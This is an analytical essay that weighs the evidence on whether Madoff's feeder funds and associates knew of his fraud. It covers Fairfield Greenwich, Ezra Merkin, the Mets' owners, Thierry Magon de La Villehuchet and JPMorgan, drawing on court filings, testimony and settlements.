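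Citco became the fund's custodian in September 1994 because Fairfield Greenwich wanted to list the fund on the Irish Stock Exchange, which required a custodian separate from the investment adviser. In practice, BLMIS did both jobs. Picard says that Citco's staff did nothing for this fund except copy BLMIS's records into their own, a practice they called "typing over", and that Citco did not work this way for the firm's other funds. Within a year of signing, Citco asked the fund to release it from liability for anything BLMIS did.

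In 2000 Citco's staff wanted assurance from Friehling & Horowitz, Madoff's accountants, that the securities existed and that Madoff held them. Picard says they never got it because Tucker ignored the request. Ger-Jan Meijer, of Citco's internal audit department, spent years questioning whether the assets existed and whether such a small accounting firm could audit BLMIS. Two other Citco employees visited BLMIS and came back "fobbed off without anything". Later, in December 2002, Meijer's colleague Albert van Nijen visited with the auditors and Daniel Lipton, Fairfield Greenwich's chief financial officer. Van Nijen reported that nobody had carried out the agreed tests and that BLMIS had "palmed off" his attempt to match Treasury bills to Madoff's books. He blamed Lipton.

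In 2006 Citco tried to resign as custodian. Picard says Fairfield Greenwich persuaded it to stay by raising its fees and finally disclosing the arrangement to investors. If so, the 2006 memorandum disclosed the custody arrangement because Citco insisted, so the disclosure is even weaker evidence of what the partners themselves thought. On 29 February 2008 Citco sent Lipton its yearly questions for BLMIS. It asked him and his colleagues for the answers more than ten times, the last on 8 December, three days before Madoff's arrest.

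In a separate case, the fund's liquidators tried to recover payments from investors who had cashed out, and a federal appeals court considered whether Citco had known of the fraud. According to Octus' *Second Circuit Shields $6B Madoff Redemptions from Clawback Under Bankruptcy Safe Harbor*, the liquidators alleged that Citco had tried three times between May 2000 and December 2002 to verify the assets, then stopped trying and accepted much higher fees. The judges concluded that on those facts Citco "suspected – but did not know" of the fraud, and was at most reckless. They ruled on the allegations without hearing evidence, and their conclusion about Citco does not settle what Fairfield Greenwich knew.

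PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), the fund's auditor, always approved its accounts, and the partners rely heavily on this. But Lipton had explained to a colleague that PwC audited the funds' financial statements, not their performance. PwC staff visited BLMIS twice. In 2002, as part of an audit of Kingate, another feeder fund, they compared some of Kingate's trades with BLMIS's records. In December 2004 they interviewed Madoff, then wrote in their report that "No testing of controls and procedures was performed" and that the visit had not been designed to detect fraud.

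Picard also relies on PwC's engagement letters, but they help him less than he suggests. They excluded the detailed testing needed to find frauds too small to distort the accounts materially, which does not describe a fund missing nearly all of its assets. His better evidence is what Lipton told PwC. Lipton was PwC's main source of information because the fund had no audit committee. In 2006 he described Friehling & Horowitz as a "boutique firm specializing in broker dealers", although Hirsch found that Fairfield Greenwich had known since at least 2005 that the firm had one employee and sales of $180,000. Lipton also did not tell PwC that the SEC was investigating BLMIS.

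Lipton testified that he thought he had watched PwC test in 2002 whether the assets existed, but then said he did not know what procedures it had performed. Van Nijen, who was in the same meeting, wrote at the time that there had been no such test, and his note is better evidence than Lipton's recollection.

Picard attributes all this to the partners knowing there were no trades and keeping anyone from finding out, but some of his own evidence supports a simpler explanation. Tucker told Citco not to ruffle Madoff's feathers because the relationship mattered too much financially. A firm that depended on Madoff's goodwill would have discouraged awkward questions whether or not it knew the answers. This explanation does not make the partners innocent, because they were selling investors independent checks while making sure those checks did not bother Madoff.

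### Tucker's visit to BLMIS in 2001

Tucker says that after the MARHedge and Barron's articles of May 2001, he called Madoff and went to BLMIS to see for himself. Madoff and Frank DiPascali, who ran the fraud with him, gave Tucker a ledger of purchases and sales and invited him to pick a stock and a date. He picked AOL Time Warner. They produced a paper record of every customer's AOL shares, including Fairfield Sentry's. Madoff then switched on a screen that he said showed BLMIS's account at DTC, the central share depository, and the number of AOL shares on it matched the total in the paper record.

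This would have been a good test if the screen had been real. Tucker had never seen a DTC screen before, took no notes, and left without a printout. He had brought no documents to compare with Madoff's and relied on his memory of trades from six months earlier. Still, he told Citco and his colleagues that he had confirmed the assets. Picard says that Fairfield later told investors it made such checks regularly.

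Picard doubts that the visit happened. The building logged nearly every visitor, and its records have no entry for Tucker that month. Madoff's calendar has no meeting with him, and his travel records suggest that he spent most of May in Europe. Picard's expert on BLMIS's computers found no sign that they could produce a fake DTC screen on demand. DiPascali described forging DTC reports, but on paper, with a special laser printer. Tucker's description of the visit also changed between his 2006 testimony to the SEC and his testimony after the arrest.

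One of Picard's inferences is weak. He argues that because the articles concerned front-running and never suggested that the assets were missing, Tucker would have checked the assets only if he already knew they were not there. But by Picard's own account, Citco had been asking since 2000 whether the assets were there. Tucker therefore had an ordinary reason to check, and he has admitted that he was worried about the same question in 2001.

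His own account reflects badly on him even if it is true. He was worried that billions of dollars did not exist, but after looking at one stock on a screen that Madoff himself had switched on, he treated the question as settled for the next seven years. If the account is false, he invented a check and reported it to people who relied on it.

The firm's statements about Madoff's options counterparties are easier to judge. These were the banks that had supposedly sold him puts and bought his calls, and nobody could check the trades with them without knowing their names. When two investors asked for the names in March 2005, Amit Vijayvergiya, who ran risk monitoring from the firm's Bermuda office, gave them Merrill Lynch and Deutsche Bank. Two months later, in a practice session for the sales staff, he spoke of 8 to 12 well-capitalized firms. Tucker told the SEC in 2006 that the counterparties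 "would almost have to be the big ones". After the arrest, Tucker admitted to Massachusetts regulators that he had never known who they were.

### The telephone call before the SEC interview

In 2005 the SEC asked Fairfield Greenwich for documents and an interview with Vijayvergiya. Before the 21 December interview, he and Mark McKeefry, the firm's general counsel, called Madoff. Both sides agree that the three men discussed BLMIS's trading and the SEC's inquiry.

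Madoff opened with "Obviously this call never took place". According to Picard, Vijayvergiya and McKeefry agreed and went along with the instructions that followed. Madoff said he would send them a set of trading guidelines by courier to give to the SEC. He also told them repeatedly not to mention options, which he said were no longer part of his model. They had good reason to know this was untrue, because their fund's offering document, which the firm reissued in 2006, still described buying puts and selling calls.

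The partners say that the two men told the SEC, before and after the call, that they were speaking to Madoff. Picard calls this incomplete and misleading. Even if it is accurate, disclosing the conversation would not have told the SEC that Madoff had dictated the answers.

The SEC mainly wanted to know whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser, and he could avoid that more easily if he seemed to be carrying out his clients' instructions rather than making their decisions. He would have had reason to coach them on this point even if every trade had been real. So the call is strong evidence that two senior people were willing to help Madoff mislead a regulator, and it should have made them suspicious of him, but it doesn't show that they knew there were no trades.

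Other evidence from the same inquiry favors the firm. Fairfield Greenwich gave the SEC eleven binders of documents, and Tucker voluntarily handed over BLMIS account statements. DiPascali later testified that this worried people at BLMIS, because the SEC could compare the firm's copies with the ones Madoff had supplied. The partners point out that the SEC's Inspector General found contradictions between their documents and Madoff's, which might have exposed him if SEC staff had followed up. A partner who knew about the fraud and wanted to protect it would presumably have asked Madoff which version to send.

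### Berman's four checks

In June 2008, after 13 years of summaries, Berman wrote to Vijayvergiya about the May statement. Several transactions did not fit the usual pairing of shares and options, and they accounted for the month's extra profit. He called the activity unusual and hard to explain and encouraged the firm to investigate. When they spoke, he urged four steps:

1. Get email confirmation of options trades on the day of the trade.
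2. Find out who the counterparties were and whether they could pay in extreme markets.
3. Audit the assets, to see whether "all funds" were there.
4. Assess whether the positions could still be sold in poor markets.

Same-day confirmations would have made it harder for BLMIS to invent trades once it knew the prices. Vijayvergiya could have called the counterparties. An outside audit of the assets would have ended the fraud.

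Picard says that Fairfield Greenwich did none of this and hid Berman's concerns. The partners point out that they faxed Madoff more than 40 questions in September 2008, including some about counterparties and the segregation of assets. On 2 October, Noel, Tucker and McKeefry met Madoff and DiPascali, with Vijayvergiya on the phone. They raised some of Berman's subjects, but about three months late and with Madoff himself. DiPascali told them that BLMIS used 20 dealers, mostly European. Vijayvergiya wrote the next day that he had not seen Madoff and DiPascali so informative in six years.

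In the emails before that meeting, Andrew Smith, a colleague, hoped to learn who the options counterparties were "just for our comfort not to tell the clients", so that the firm could tell clients it was monitoring the counterparties. He seems to have believed they existed without ever having checked.

### Trades that could not have happened

Picard hired Hirsch, who has 45 years' experience in alternative investments, to examine what a competent manager would have learned from the firm's documents. She worked as if she were checking BLMIS herself, using public information and the records Fairfield Greenwich held at the time. According to Picard's summary of her findings, as early as 1997 BLMIS was reporting trades for the Fairfield accounts in volumes greater than the whole market's, and at prices outside the day's range.

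The price findings are more damaging than the volume findings, which Madoff could answer with his usual claim that he traded options privately with banks. A day's high and low are the highest and lowest prices at which anybody reported a trade. If BLMIS claimed to have bought shares below the low, somebody must have sold to Madoff for less than every other buyer paid. One such entry might be a typing mistake, but mistakes do not explain a pattern over many years. Hirsch also lists smaller oddities, such as a trade confirmation marked "sold" for a trade the statement listed as "bought", and a holding in a security that no longer existed.

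She did this work long after Madoff confessed, for $535 an hour, and hindsight makes patterns easy to see. But in 2003, before he confessed, she reviewed another fund for a client, questioned whether there was enough market volume for the money Madoff claimed to manage, and advised the client to leave.

The partners say that Vijayvergiya's staff checked reported trades against public sources to confirm they fell within the day's price range, but Picard disputes this. If the staff did check, they should have found some of the prices that Hirsch found, and the partners would have to explain that. If the staff did not check, the firm was less diligent than it says, but also less likely to have known.

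Hirsch concludes that the documents showed no trading, but this doesn't establish what the partners understood. Picard concedes that what matters is "whether a particular defendant understood what those red flags showed". Vijayvergiya's handwritten notebooks are more direct evidence of that. In one from early 2006 he wrote that operational risk and fraud were a "big concern". In another, covering March 2007 to September 2008, he listed "BLM fraudulent (tickets etc?)" as a risk. The tickets are the trade confirmations, so he had at least considered that Madoff might be inventing trades. But listing bad possibilities is part of a risk officer's job, and the entry doesn't show how likely he thought this one was.

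### The case that they believed Madoff

The partners' expert is Cameron Funkhouser, a former investigator at FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator. Picard quotes him as writing that "it is irrational to believe Defendants would invest their personal funds" with Madoff if they knew he was running a Ponzi scheme. The partners give these figures for late 2008:

| Investor | Money exposed to Madoff |
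|---|---|
| Noel and his family | At least $15 million, about $5 million of it added in late 2008 |
| Andrés Piedrahita, a senior partner, and his wife Corina, Noel's daughter | Over $10 million |
| Tucker and his wife | $9 million in a new fund, Greenwich Emerald |
| Vijayvergiya | Over 40% of his net worth, including his whole pension |

Picard replies that there is no independent evidence for most of these figures, though he accepts that Noel and Tucker put money into the Emerald funds, which Fairfield Greenwich launched in 2008 to invest in a version of Madoff's strategy that used borrowed money. He adds that the fees of more than $800 million dwarfed any losses, and the first three rows do come to only about $34 million, or 4% of the fees. But this shows only that the partners could afford to lose the money, and people who can afford to lose $5 million still do not usually give it to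 someone they know is stealing it.

He also suggests that they may have invested to keep the scheme alive a little longer. A partner who knew the truth would have had a motive, because exposure would end the fees and bring lawsuits like this one. But the amounts are too small to make the suggestion convincing. Clients were asking Madoff for about $7 billion, so the Noels' $5 million would have made no difference unless it helped persuade others to invest.

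Vijayvergiya's pension is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fairfield Sentry was the only investment the Bermuda office's pension plan offered. He tried to sell his pension's shares in the fund in December 2008. Picard treats this as a sign that he knew of the fraud, though plenty of people were selling investments that autumn without knowing of any fraud.

DiPascali's testimony also helps the partners. He told a criminal jury in 2013 that BLMIS classed Tucker as a professional client, for whom it had to invent more detailed returns. When a lawyer asked whether he and Madoff had "outfoxed even the smartest attorneys at Fairfield Greenwich", he said yes. DiPascali was cooperating with prosecutors and had little to gain by protecting Tucker, but the question came from the defense, and he could only say how Tucker had appeared to him.

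I find the private emails more persuasive than either. 

In October 2003 the fund's estimated value fell by about $30 million in a week, and BLMIS blamed Bank of America's shares. Vijayvergiya calculated that they explained only 20% of the drop and sent his analysis to Lipton, who forwarded it to Tucker. That December he speculated to Philip Toub, another partner, about whether Madoff would accept an annual return of around 8%, when he had never had one below 9%. In 2004 Tucker told colleagues that Madoff had "lit into" him for revealing the timing of trades to investors. People who knew that the trades were fictional probably would not have discussed them like this among themselves.

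Picard suggests that Vijayvergiya may have kept his more than 4,000 pages of notebooks to protect himself when the fraud came out. If so, it was strange to write down that Madoff might be a fraud.

The partners go further and argue that red flags are irrelevant to whether they had actual knowledge, meaning direct and clear awareness of the fraud. That seems too strong, because someone who notices enough warnings may work out the truth, and a jury may infer that he did. But there is much better evidence that the partners noticed warnings than that they concluded there were no trades. The money they left with Madoff is good evidence that they did not know of the fraud. They might have left it there even if they suspected him, though, because a partner who withdrew his own money would have alarmed his clients and offended the man who provided his income.

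### What courts and regulators have decided

In 2009 the Massachusetts securities regulator filed a complaint against two Fairfield Greenwich companies, alleging inadequate due diligence. The companies settled that September without admitting wrongdoing. The partners stress that the regulator never alleged that the companies knew of the fraud. The SEC took testimony from Vijayvergiya and others after Madoff's arrest and has not brought a case against any of the people Picard is suing.

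Investors brought a class action, *Anwar v. Fairfield Greenwich*, against the firm and the companies that provided its administration, custody and accounting. Claims Journal (2010) reported that Judge Victor Marrero narrowed the claims in a 201-page ruling but let the case proceed. He dismissed the fraud claims against Piedrahita. On a motion to dismiss, a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support the claims, so the ruling is not a finding that anyone committed fraud.

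The bankruptcy court applied the same test in Picard's case when it refused to dismiss his complaint. It listed allegations that would establish the partners' knowledge if he proved them, including the options volumes, the lies to the SEC, and Tucker's concern in 2001 that the assets were not there.

In December 2025 the partners asked the court for partial summary judgment, which would decide part of the case without a trial. They rely on a section of the Bankruptcy Code that protects payments made under securities contracts. It would limit Picard to recovering money paid out in the two years before the collapse, or six years if he can prove that the recipients knew of the fraud. He filed his opposition on 26 January 2026, arguing that only a jury can decide what the partners knew. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

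## Managers and investors who were warned privately and stayed

Most of the doubts about Madoff that reached Fairfield Greenwich came from people it was paying. Ezra Merkin, another New York fund manager, heard doubts from colleagues and investors he had known for years. The owners of the New York Mets baseball team heard them from their business partners, and Thierry Magon de La Villehuchet, a French fund manager in New York, heard them from Markopolos's team. All four still had money with Madoff when he was arrested.

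### Ezra Merkin's funds

Merkin was a well-known philanthropist and a former chairman of GMAC, General Motors' financing arm. He met Madoff in the late 1980s, and his father, also an investor, thought highly of Madoff. In 1992 Merkin set up Ascot Partners and an offshore counterpart, Ascot Fund, which put nearly all their assets into BLMIS. By the end of 2008 Ascot held $1.7 billion, on paper, for about 300 investors. Merkin also ran two other funds, Ariel and Gabriel, which had about a quarter of their $2.7 billion with Madoff.

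New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, sued Merkin in April 2009. According to VINnews's report on the complaint, about 85% of Ascot's investors did not know that Madoff had their money. The attorney general cited a presentation in which Merkin led a non-profit organization to believe that only 15% of Ascot was with Madoff. New York University had $94 million in Ariel and claimed $24 million in losses, according to a press report reposted by Lunsford Money (2009). FA Magazine lists the university among the clients who said they did not know where their money had gone. Investors who did not know of Madoff's role depended on Merkin to ask about him.

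Ascot charged 1% to 1.5% of its assets each year. By 2008, 1.5% of its $1.7 billion came to about $25.5 million. Cuomo put Merkin's total fees at $470 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New York charges Madoff ‘feeder’ Ezra Merkin with fraud* (2009), while an exhibit in Picard's later lawsuit listed $685 million through 2007 for all of Merkin's funds. Even if Ascot had paid $25.5 million every year from 1992 to 2007, it would account for only $408 million of that larger total, so a good part of the rest came from Ariel and Gabriel, which kept most of their money outside Madoff's firm.

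### What people told Merkin, and what he replied

Judge Stuart Bernstein's 2017 *Memorandum Decision Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions* reviewed the evidence to decide whether Picard's case against Merkin should go to trial. Much of that evidence is testimony that witnesses gave decades after the conversations they described.

In 1992 Victor Teicher, who managed money for Gabriel and Ariel, told Merkin that Madoff's returns were too consistent and suggested that he not invest. Teicher also disliked that BLMIS cleared its own trades. Most managers leave clearing, the exchange of shares and money after a trade, to an outside firm, whose records show independently that the trade took place. Teicher's colleague Jack Mayer remembered him warning Merkin that BLMIS could be a Ponzi scheme. Teicher did not remember that conversation but said it would not surprise him.

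The investor Joel Ehrenkranz had the same worry about clearing, but he put money into Ascot after Merkin promised to provide the independent verification that BLMIS lacked. Ehrenkranz withdrew it by the end of 1995 because Madoff's steady gains "belied logic", and he told Merkin many times that they were almost impossible. Joshua Nash, who had invested in Gabriel, told Merkin that the lack of a major accounting firm was a red flag. Merkin already knew that Madoff's auditor, Friehling & Horowitz, had only one active accountant.

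Merkin's file on Madoff included a 1996 analysis of Primeo, which he took to be another Madoff feeder fund. The analysis showed steady gains whether the S&P 500 rose or fell, a pattern Markopolos later found impossible. Merkin also received the skeptical Barron's article by email on 6 May 2001, a day before its publication date, according to an exhibit list in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Joint Appendix* (2013).

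He recorded a telephone call with Madoff in January 2002 and put a partial transcript in the file. On the call, he said that nobody knew how much money Madoff managed and that he had given up guessing, although he noted that size normally affects an investment's profits. He guessed that Madoff charged 3% to 4%. When he heard it was less than 1.5%, he attributed the low fee to Madoff's character. "I don't really care, because I've made my peace with Bernie," he said. He also said he told people who wanted to know how Madoff did it, "don't ask so many questions. Sit tight."

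In June 2003 Merkin spoke by phone with the founder and the research director of a firm that was checking Ascot for its clients. The research director testified that Merkin admitted there were things he did not understand, advised against ever making a big investment with Madoff, and joked that the world would one day speak of a Madoff scheme instead of a Ponzi scheme. The founder gave a somewhat different account. If the research director remembered correctly, Merkin was advising others to limit their exposure while running a fund that had almost all its money with Madoff.

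In August 2005, a group of Connecticut hedge funds called Bayou turned out to be a Ponzi scheme. On 7 September, Merkin emailed several people, whom Picard identifies as other fund managers, a list of six subjects they should all raise with the managers they invested with. The list included the clearing firm, the auditor and any brokerage the manager owned. Madoff cleared his trades through his own brokerage and had a one-man auditor. Bernstein found no evidence that Merkin did anything to check BLMIS afterwards. Merkin did discuss Bayou with Madoff, and told him that whenever there was a scam in the hedge fund industry, "someone's gonna call about Bernie".

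### How far Merkin suspected Madoff

Merkin has always said that Madoff deceived him too. He knew that Madoff had been chairman of Nasdaq and that the SEC had investigated Madoff more than once without finding fraud. Other clients praised Madoff, and Merkin spoke to him about once a month for years. Merkin's staff entered every trade confirmation into their own system and compared them with the monthly statements. BDO Seidman, his funds' auditor, tested the prices of securities against an independent source such as Bloomberg. Jeffrey Weingarten, an expert witness for Merkin, called all this adequate due diligence.

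Merkin's staff did a fair amount of checking, but they mostly compared BLMIS's documents with other BLMIS documents. When a confirmation and a statement disagreed, they called Frank DiPascali, who sent extra confirmations to "make the numbers tie". Checking against Bloomberg could show that a price was plausible, but not that anyone had traded at it. None of this was the independent verification that Merkin had promised Ehrenkranz.

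Merkin also said he was reassured by how easily he could withdraw money. But when Ascot withdrew some, Madoff called to complain, and Merkin apologized.

Merkin's best evidence that he trusted Madoff is the $110 million he says he and his family had in the funds. Bernstein gave this little weight, partly because Merkin was vague about whose money the figure included, a reasonable objection. Bernstein also pointed to the $685 million in fees, but, as with the Fairfield Greenwich partners, the fees show only that Merkin could afford the loss. The investment is good evidence that Merkin did not know about the fraud, but weaker evidence that he never suspected it.

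In 2014 Bernstein thought the Ponzi jokes did not show that Merkin knew of the fraud, but by 2017 he had changed his mind and asked why Merkin would joke about it "if the thought wasn't in his mind". The jokes are weak evidence by themselves, since people also joke about ideas they find absurd. The Bayou email is stronger evidence because Merkin was serious when he wrote it. He evidently understood which features of a fund should prompt questions, and he had seen several of them in Madoff's operation, yet he had told people not to ask about Madoff.

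Merkin may still have believed that there was an innocent explanation, or that Madoff was breaking some rule but making real money. This evidence does not show how likely Merkin thought it was that the trades did not exist. Bernstein decided only that a trial should settle whether Merkin had been willfully blind, meaning that he thought fraud highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.

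### Merkin's settlements

JTA reported that Cuomo's complaint accused Merkin of misleading investors who thought he was managing their money himself. It did not allege that he knew about the Ponzi scheme. Merkin's lawyer called the lawsuit hasty and ill-conceived. In June 2012 Merkin settled with Cuomo's successor, Eric Schneiderman, for $410 million. Schneiderman did not accuse him of knowing about the scheme either (CNNMoney, 2012).

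Under the terms set out by New York Attorney General Eric Schneiderman, Merkin would pay $405 million to investors over three years and $5 million to the state for its costs. Eligible investors could receive more than 40% of their cash losses, depending on the size of the loss, but those who had known about Madoff's role would get a smaller share. Schneiderman evidently thought they had a weaker claim than investors who believed Merkin was managing their money.

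Picard tried to void this settlement because he was pursuing Merkin himself. A federal appeals court refused to void it in 2014, and four days later Bernstein threw out most of Picard's case, as Business Insurance's *Judge cuts back Madoff trustee lawsuit* reported. Bernstein ruled that Picard had not alleged facts showing that Merkin actually knew of the fraud, but he let the claim of willful blindness continue. Ariel and Gabriel, by then under a receiver, settled separately with Picard without admitting wrongdoing, according to Business Recorder.

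Merkin and the Ascot funds settled with Picard in June 2018, avoiding what Bloomberg Law's *Madoff Investor Merkin Agrees to Pay Victims $280 Million* (2018) said would have been the first major trial in one of Picard's lawsuits. They agreed to pay $280 million, which SIPC described as everything Ascot Partners had withdrawn from BLMIS in the two years before the collapse. In return, Picard accepted Ascot's claim for its losses. According to HedgeNordic (2018), Merkin would use the money due on that claim to finance the settlement and pass the rest to Ascot's investors. Neither he nor his family could receive any of the remainder. The $280 million is therefore a poor measure of what he paid out of his own pocket.

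### The Mets' owners and their business partners

In the summer of 2003, Noreen Harrington, chief investment officer of the new hedge fund firm Sterling Stamos, visited Merkin. She told him what checks her firm would have to make before investing in Ascot. By her account, he refused to allow any and told her, "This is a privilege. You don't get to ask questions."

Harrington had gone to see Madoff because Saul Katz wanted the investment. Katz and Fred Wilpon led Sterling Equities, a group of partners who owned the Mets and a large real estate business. They had invested directly with Madoff since the 1980s and administered 483 BLMIS accounts for themselves, their families, friends and employees. In 2002 they joined Peter Stamos, an investment professional, in forming Sterling Stamos, partly to reduce their dependence on Madoff.

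Picard sued the partners. His lawyers, Baker & Hostetler, presented his evidence in the *Trustee’s Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, filed in February 2012. The partners' answer is in Davis Polk & Wardwell's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Further Support of Defendants’ Motion*. Both are lawyers' arguments, and no court has decided what the partners believed.

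Harrington testified that she and a colleague, Ashok Chachra, analyzed the returns after her meeting with Merkin and found that they matched neither the stock market nor the strategy that was supposed to produce them. Merkin had told her that Madoff sold everything and moved into cash at the end of each month, but she could find no trace in the market of sales that large. She told Saul Katz, his relative David Katz and Stamos that the returns either came from illegal front-running or were "fiction". Saul Katz became angry and demanded specifics. She offered to change her mind if Madoff would answer her questions in person, but she never got the meeting. When Stamos told her that the firm would invest through Merkin anyway, she resigned.

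Davis Polk & Wardwell respond that nobody in the room believed her, that she gave Katz no facts, and that she admitted she could be wrong. Even if everything she said is true, it is evidence that Katz heard a warning, not that he accepted it. It is harder to judge whether she gave him facts. Her account of the analysis is detailed, and Picard cites 2003 emails that describe her concerns, but Sterling Stamos did not produce the analysis itself.

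The bank Merrill Lynch later bought half of Sterling Stamos. Kevin Dunleavy, a Merrill executive, testified that its staff objected to Madoff because he held his clients' securities and also executed and cleared their trades. He said Merrill made Sterling Stamos give up its Madoff investments before the purchase, and that he told Katz why Merrill would not market Madoff to its clients. The partners reply that Sterling Stamos never had any Madoff investments, and that Merrill was worried about whether Madoff suited ordinary customers. They add that moving some of Madoff's business to Merrill would have satisfied the bank.

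The testimony about Stamos is more confused. In late 2004 he had his family close its four accounts at BLMIS. After Madoff's arrest, he and Chachra told investors in emails that they had advised the Katz and Wilpon families for years to take their money out. Under oath, Stamos said that he had thought Madoff one of the most honest and honorable men, and that he had never warned the partners of any sign of fraud. He had reason to exaggerate his foresight to frightened investors, but he may also have had reason to favor the partners in his testimony, because they still held interests in his firm when the dispute over it reached the judge. Both versions could be largely true if he advised the families to withdraw money to avoid having so much with one manager. His brother Basil gave that reason, along with Madoff's secrecy, for closing the Stamos family's own accounts.

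### What Madoff's returns did for Sterling

Picard argues that the partners did not want to learn the truth because their businesses had come to depend on Madoff. They projected $34 million of income from him for 2002, which Picard's lawyers calculated was 59% of Sterling's expected operating cash flow. Between 2001 and 2007, Sterling kept 59% to 87% of its liquid assets at BLMIS.

The partners also used Madoff to profit from other people's money. The Mets postponed part of some players' salaries, paid the players interest in the meantime, and invested an equal sum with Madoff. Len Labita, the team's controller, explained that if they paid 8% and earned 10%, they kept 2%. On $10 million, that is $200,000 a year. Katz also had money that would have gone to disability insurance for certain players put into a BLMIS account, which became known as "Saul's cookie jar".

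Starting in 2000, the partners borrowed from banks against their BLMIS accounts and invested the money with Madoff, calling these loans "double ups". Their Madoff-related debt rose from $102 million in 2001 to $237 million in 2007. Under some of the loan agreements, a serious problem at Madoff's firm counted as a default, and the partners had personally guaranteed many of the loans. Stamos had warned them that even an investigation of Madoff might freeze their accounts and lead the banks to demand repayment. The loans gave the partners a strong reason to avoid learning of a fraud, but also a reason to find out early, because the debt made a collapse much more expensive.

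In 2004 the partners asked to withdraw $54 million to buy back the Mets' broadcasting rights. Madoff told them that the withdrawal might lower their returns and offered to lend them the money instead. Saul Katz and Wilpon then signed a letter describing the loan as an investment by Madoff's wife, Ruth. They admitted under oath that the letter was inaccurate. Katz accepted that their banks' limits on borrowing were a possible reason for the inaccuracy, though the partners deny hiding the money from the banks. The loan offer should have puzzled them, since a manager who really held their shares could have sold $54 million worth. They repaid Madoff once their bank financing came through, which returned the cash to BLMIS.

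In 2001, about when the partners were passing around the MARHedge and Barron's articles, Charles Klein of American Securities told them about a fraud insurance policy that covered theft. Klein also invested with Madoff. In internal papers, his firm called it a "Madoff Policy" and described it as protection mainly against a Ponzi scheme. The partners looked into buying one, but David Katz testified that they decided against it because it was expensive and would not have covered the sums they had invested.

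Picard treats this as proof that they saw a risk of fraud. They probably saw some risk, but people insure their houses without thinking a fire is likely. There is no evidence that Klein's firm shared its view of the policy with the partners, who went on adding money to BLMIS without insurance.

### The partners' answer

The Mets' owners say they were customers of a brokerage that had been registered and regulated for more than 40 years, and that customers have no duty to investigate their broker. Judge Jed Rakoff had already ruled that carelessness was not enough to make them liable. On this view, Merkin and Fairfield Greenwich charged investors for their judgment, whereas the owners were investing for themselves, much like people who put their pay into a bank. The comparison is weaker for the accounts they administered for friends and employees, and weaker still for the "double ups", since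 ordinary bank customers do not borrow against their accounts to earn a guaranteed spread.

The Mets' owners also dispute that they lived off Madoff's profits. They had deposited about $1.4 billion over nearly 25 years and withdrawn about $1.7 billion, so what they took out was mostly their own money. When the Mets needed cash for wages, the team withdrew money it had earned from tickets and other sales. The owners say the collapse hurt them because they lost their savings, not because the returns stopped. But they had shown lenders a projection of $34 million in income from Madoff for 2002.

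Two facts support the partners' claim that they sincerely trusted Madoff. They regularly gave banks their BLMIS statements as security for loans, which would have been reckless if they thought the statements were probably false. And Dunleavy, whom Picard relies on, testified that Katz urged Sterling Stamos's board to invest with Madoff in 2008, when Katz already knew that Merrill objected. Someone avoiding the truth would probably not have invited Merrill's due diligence staff to look at Madoff again.

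The evidence that the partners avoided the question is that they were friends of Madoff's and, according to Picard, never asked him about the 2001 articles. They also did not check on him after losing millions of dollars in Bayou. This looks more like loyalty and complacency than fear of the answer, though the two are hard to tell apart in people who never asked. It is also unclear whether Harrington's accusation had any effect on Katz after he stopped being angry.

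A jury was due to consider the question on 19 March 2012. That day the partners agreed to pay $162 million, and Picard, who had originally sought about $1 billion, dropped the allegation of willful blindness. Some of the partners' accounts had lost cash, which gave them claims of about $178 million against the BLMIS estate. Payments on those claims would go toward the settlement first, so the final cost to the partners depended on how much Picard recovered from everyone else.

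### Thierry Magon de La Villehuchet

Thierry Magon de La Villehuchet co-founded Access International Advisors, a New York firm that placed European clients' money with Madoff. Access took Markopolos on a marketing trip to Europe in 2002, hoping to sell Rampart's options product there. Markopolos's team warned La Villehuchet about Madoff, but he left his clients' money with Madoff, along with his own and his family's. He died by suicide in New York in December 2008, less than two weeks after Madoff's arrest.

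He and his family had money with Madoff, which suggests that his trust was sincere. He had also known Madoff as a reliable manager for years, and the people who warned him worked for, or with, a firm that wanted to sell a competing product. Their interest in a sale was a poor reason to dismiss their calculations, though it is understandable that he did.

La Villehuchet earned fees for choosing managers, and he had heard a specific accusation that he could have tested. It is much harder to establish than in Merkin's case whether he made inquiries that satisfied him or preferred not to make them, because Merkin and Katz had to answer lawyers' questions under oath and he never did. His death is not evidence of what he had believed while Madoff was still paying.

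## JPMorgan and HSBC, banks that put their doubts in writing

La Villehuchet left little evidence of what he thought about Madoff, but employees of JPMorgan Chase, the American bank that held Madoff's main account, discussed their suspicions in emails and memos and eventually reported them to the British authorities. The bank admitted this in January 2014 in a statement of facts attached to an agreement with federal prosecutors, the U.S. Department of Justice's *JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A* (2014). The two sides negotiated the text, so it may omit points they could not agree on. But JPMorgan accepted that it was accurate and promised not to contradict it, which makes it stronger evidence than the allegations that Fairfield Greenwich's partners still dispute.

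### Madoff's account in New York

From 1986 until his arrest, Madoff ran the fraud through a group of accounts known as the 703 Account, at JPMorgan and the banks that merged into it. About $150 billion came in, almost all of it from his clients. He never used the account to buy their shares or options, or to send money to another broker to buy them. The money stayed in the account or was held in government securities and short-term company debt in linked accounts.

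The banker responsible for Madoff had to certify periodically that the relationship met the bank's standards, and he did so from the mid-1990s until he retired in early 2008. He thought the account paid rent and other routine expenses and held perhaps tens of millions of dollars. From about 2005 its balance was well over $1 billion. He said he renewed the certification each year because nobody had brought him any adverse information. Three months after Madoff's arrest, the compliance department sent his successor a form letter asking him to certify the client again.

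JPMorgan also had software that looked for unusual activity. On 3 January 2007 Madoff's account received $757.2 million, 27 times its recent daily average and nearly all from feeder funds, and the software flagged it. The investigators tried to open the bank's file on Madoff's business, got an error message, looked at his company's website, and closed the alert because the transfers did not seem unusual for that account. They closed another alert in July 2008 in the same way. Comparing the account with its own history was a poor test because it had been used for the same fraud for 20 years.

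In the 1990s, staff of the private bank, which served wealthy individuals, noticed that almost every day Madoff wrote one of their clients a check for tens of millions of dollars from an account at a second bank. He covered the check later that day from the 703 Account, and the client sent the same amount back to that account. Because JPMorgan credited the money before the checks had cleared, Madoff earned interest on a balance he did not have. In November 1994 an employee called the daily cost "outrageous" in a memo and telephoned Madoff and the client. The client said he did not mind, since Madoff "makes a lot of money for my account".

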